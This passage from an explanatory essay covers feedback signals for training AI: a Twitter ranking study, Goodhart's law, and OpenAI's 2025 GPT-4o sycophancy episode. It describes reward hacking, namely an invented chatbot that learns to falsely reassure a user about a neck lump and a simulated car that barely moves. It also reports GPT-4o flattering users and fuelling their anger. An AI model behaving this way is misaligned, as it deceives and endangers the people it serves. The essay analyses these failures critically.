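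Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
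| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users said they wanted the political tweets it selected slightly less than those from a chronological list. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted, though the two were not opposites.

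With the algorithm, readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies want people to come back. A system rewarded for raising readers' arousal might well choose similar tweets, because anger and delight both raise it.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore reproduce their prejudices too.

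An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. The two results may differ because many people stand by their political loyalties on reflection but would disown a racial bias. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from readers' own side. The researchers chose to favour less hostility rather than inferring that preference from the data.

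The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. The pool of tweets for the stated-preference feed was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it. The study also compares engagement with people's quick answers after each tweet, rather than with what they would endorse after reflection.

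### When the signal becomes the target

A signal can track preferences well until a system learns to produce it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users calm, and one of them asks about a lump in their neck. These are invented scores out of 10 for four possible answers:

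| Answer | Calm | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rudely tells the user to see a doctor | 2 | 6 |
| Kindly tells the user to see a doctor this week | 5 | 9 |
| Changes the subject | 7 | 0 |
| Says that lumps are nearly always harmless | 8 | 3 |

At first, the chatbot's answers differ mainly in politeness, and users' calm is a good guide to usefulness because polite answers are both more calming and more useful than rude ones. Once training has removed the rudeness, the main way to make users calmer is to change the content, so the chatbot learns to reassure people who should be worried. The simulated car similarly avoided stressful situations by barely moving.

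People cannot fake an involuntary reaction, but they also cannot withhold one from a system that has learned to trigger it. A user who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can stop clicking thumbs-up, but cannot stop their pulse from slowing at a soothing phrase.

Developers can limit the damage by giving the signal little weight, keeping the model close to an earlier version, and testing the model on a separate measure not used in training. These precautions help only if the separate measure can detect the problem and developers act on it.

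### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Deliberate feedback can fail in the same way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

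A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

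This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the clicks, so nobody outside it can tell how much the clicks contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

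The case is evidence against treating clicks as more trustworthy than reactions. Users' deliberate feedback was misleading, while the testers' vague unease was a sign of a real problem. But the unease was not enough to identify the problem, since some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI would have had to investigate further to find out what was wrong.

### Letting a reaction prompt a question

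This suggests a compromise in which a reaction only prompts a question. If a sensor detects unease, the assistant asks whether something was wrong, and only the person's reply enters the training data. Jeon and colleagues provide a way to decide when to ask, by comparing how much a robot can expect to learn from each kind of feedback with the burden on the person of giving it. In their experiments, a robot that knew little learned most from demonstrations, and comparisons became more useful later.

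Even an unreliable signal can help a developer choose which answers to ask people about. In the earlier invented example, discomfort caused only 70 of the 250 peaks in skin conductance. Still, asking about the 250 answers that coincided with those peaks could reveal up to 70 cases of discomfort, compared with about 25 from asking about 250 answers chosen at random.

Critics of sensors could object that the developer still has to record people's bodies, and that asking about a reaction may be intrusive. Someone who has just read about a miscarriage may not want a chatbot to remark that they seem upset. People may also start to control their faces if they learn that a frown leads to a question. An assistant could ask less pointedly or offer a private form at the end, but the developer would still need consent to record people.

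A defender of involuntary signals could object that the compromise lets what people say override their reactions, even when they cannot explain those reactions. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one than it seems, because the assistant can ask people to choose between two revised answers, which they can do without knowing why they reacted. If someone keeps choosing answers that make them uneasy, as the filmgoer would, the developer has a reason not to try to remove the unease.

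The compromise does not fully protect against Goodhart's law either. If a company rewards an assistant for receiving few complaints, and asks people about their experience only when they seem uneasy, the assistant can improve its score by soothing people so that fewer are asked. The company would also have to ask some people at random, including those who seem content.

Sometimes there is no time to ask what a reaction means. If a person flinches as a robot arm approaches their face, the arm should stop first, because stopping does little harm and a collision could injure them. But the flinch may not reflect a lasting preference, so the robot should not conclude that it must never approach.

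Other people, including infants and some people with advanced dementia, cannot answer at all. Their reactions may be the best evidence of what they want, and ignoring those reactions would be worse than interpreting them imperfectly. But someone else then has to decide what a grimace means and whether to act on it, and a carer who knows the person will often judge this better than a model trained on data from strangers.
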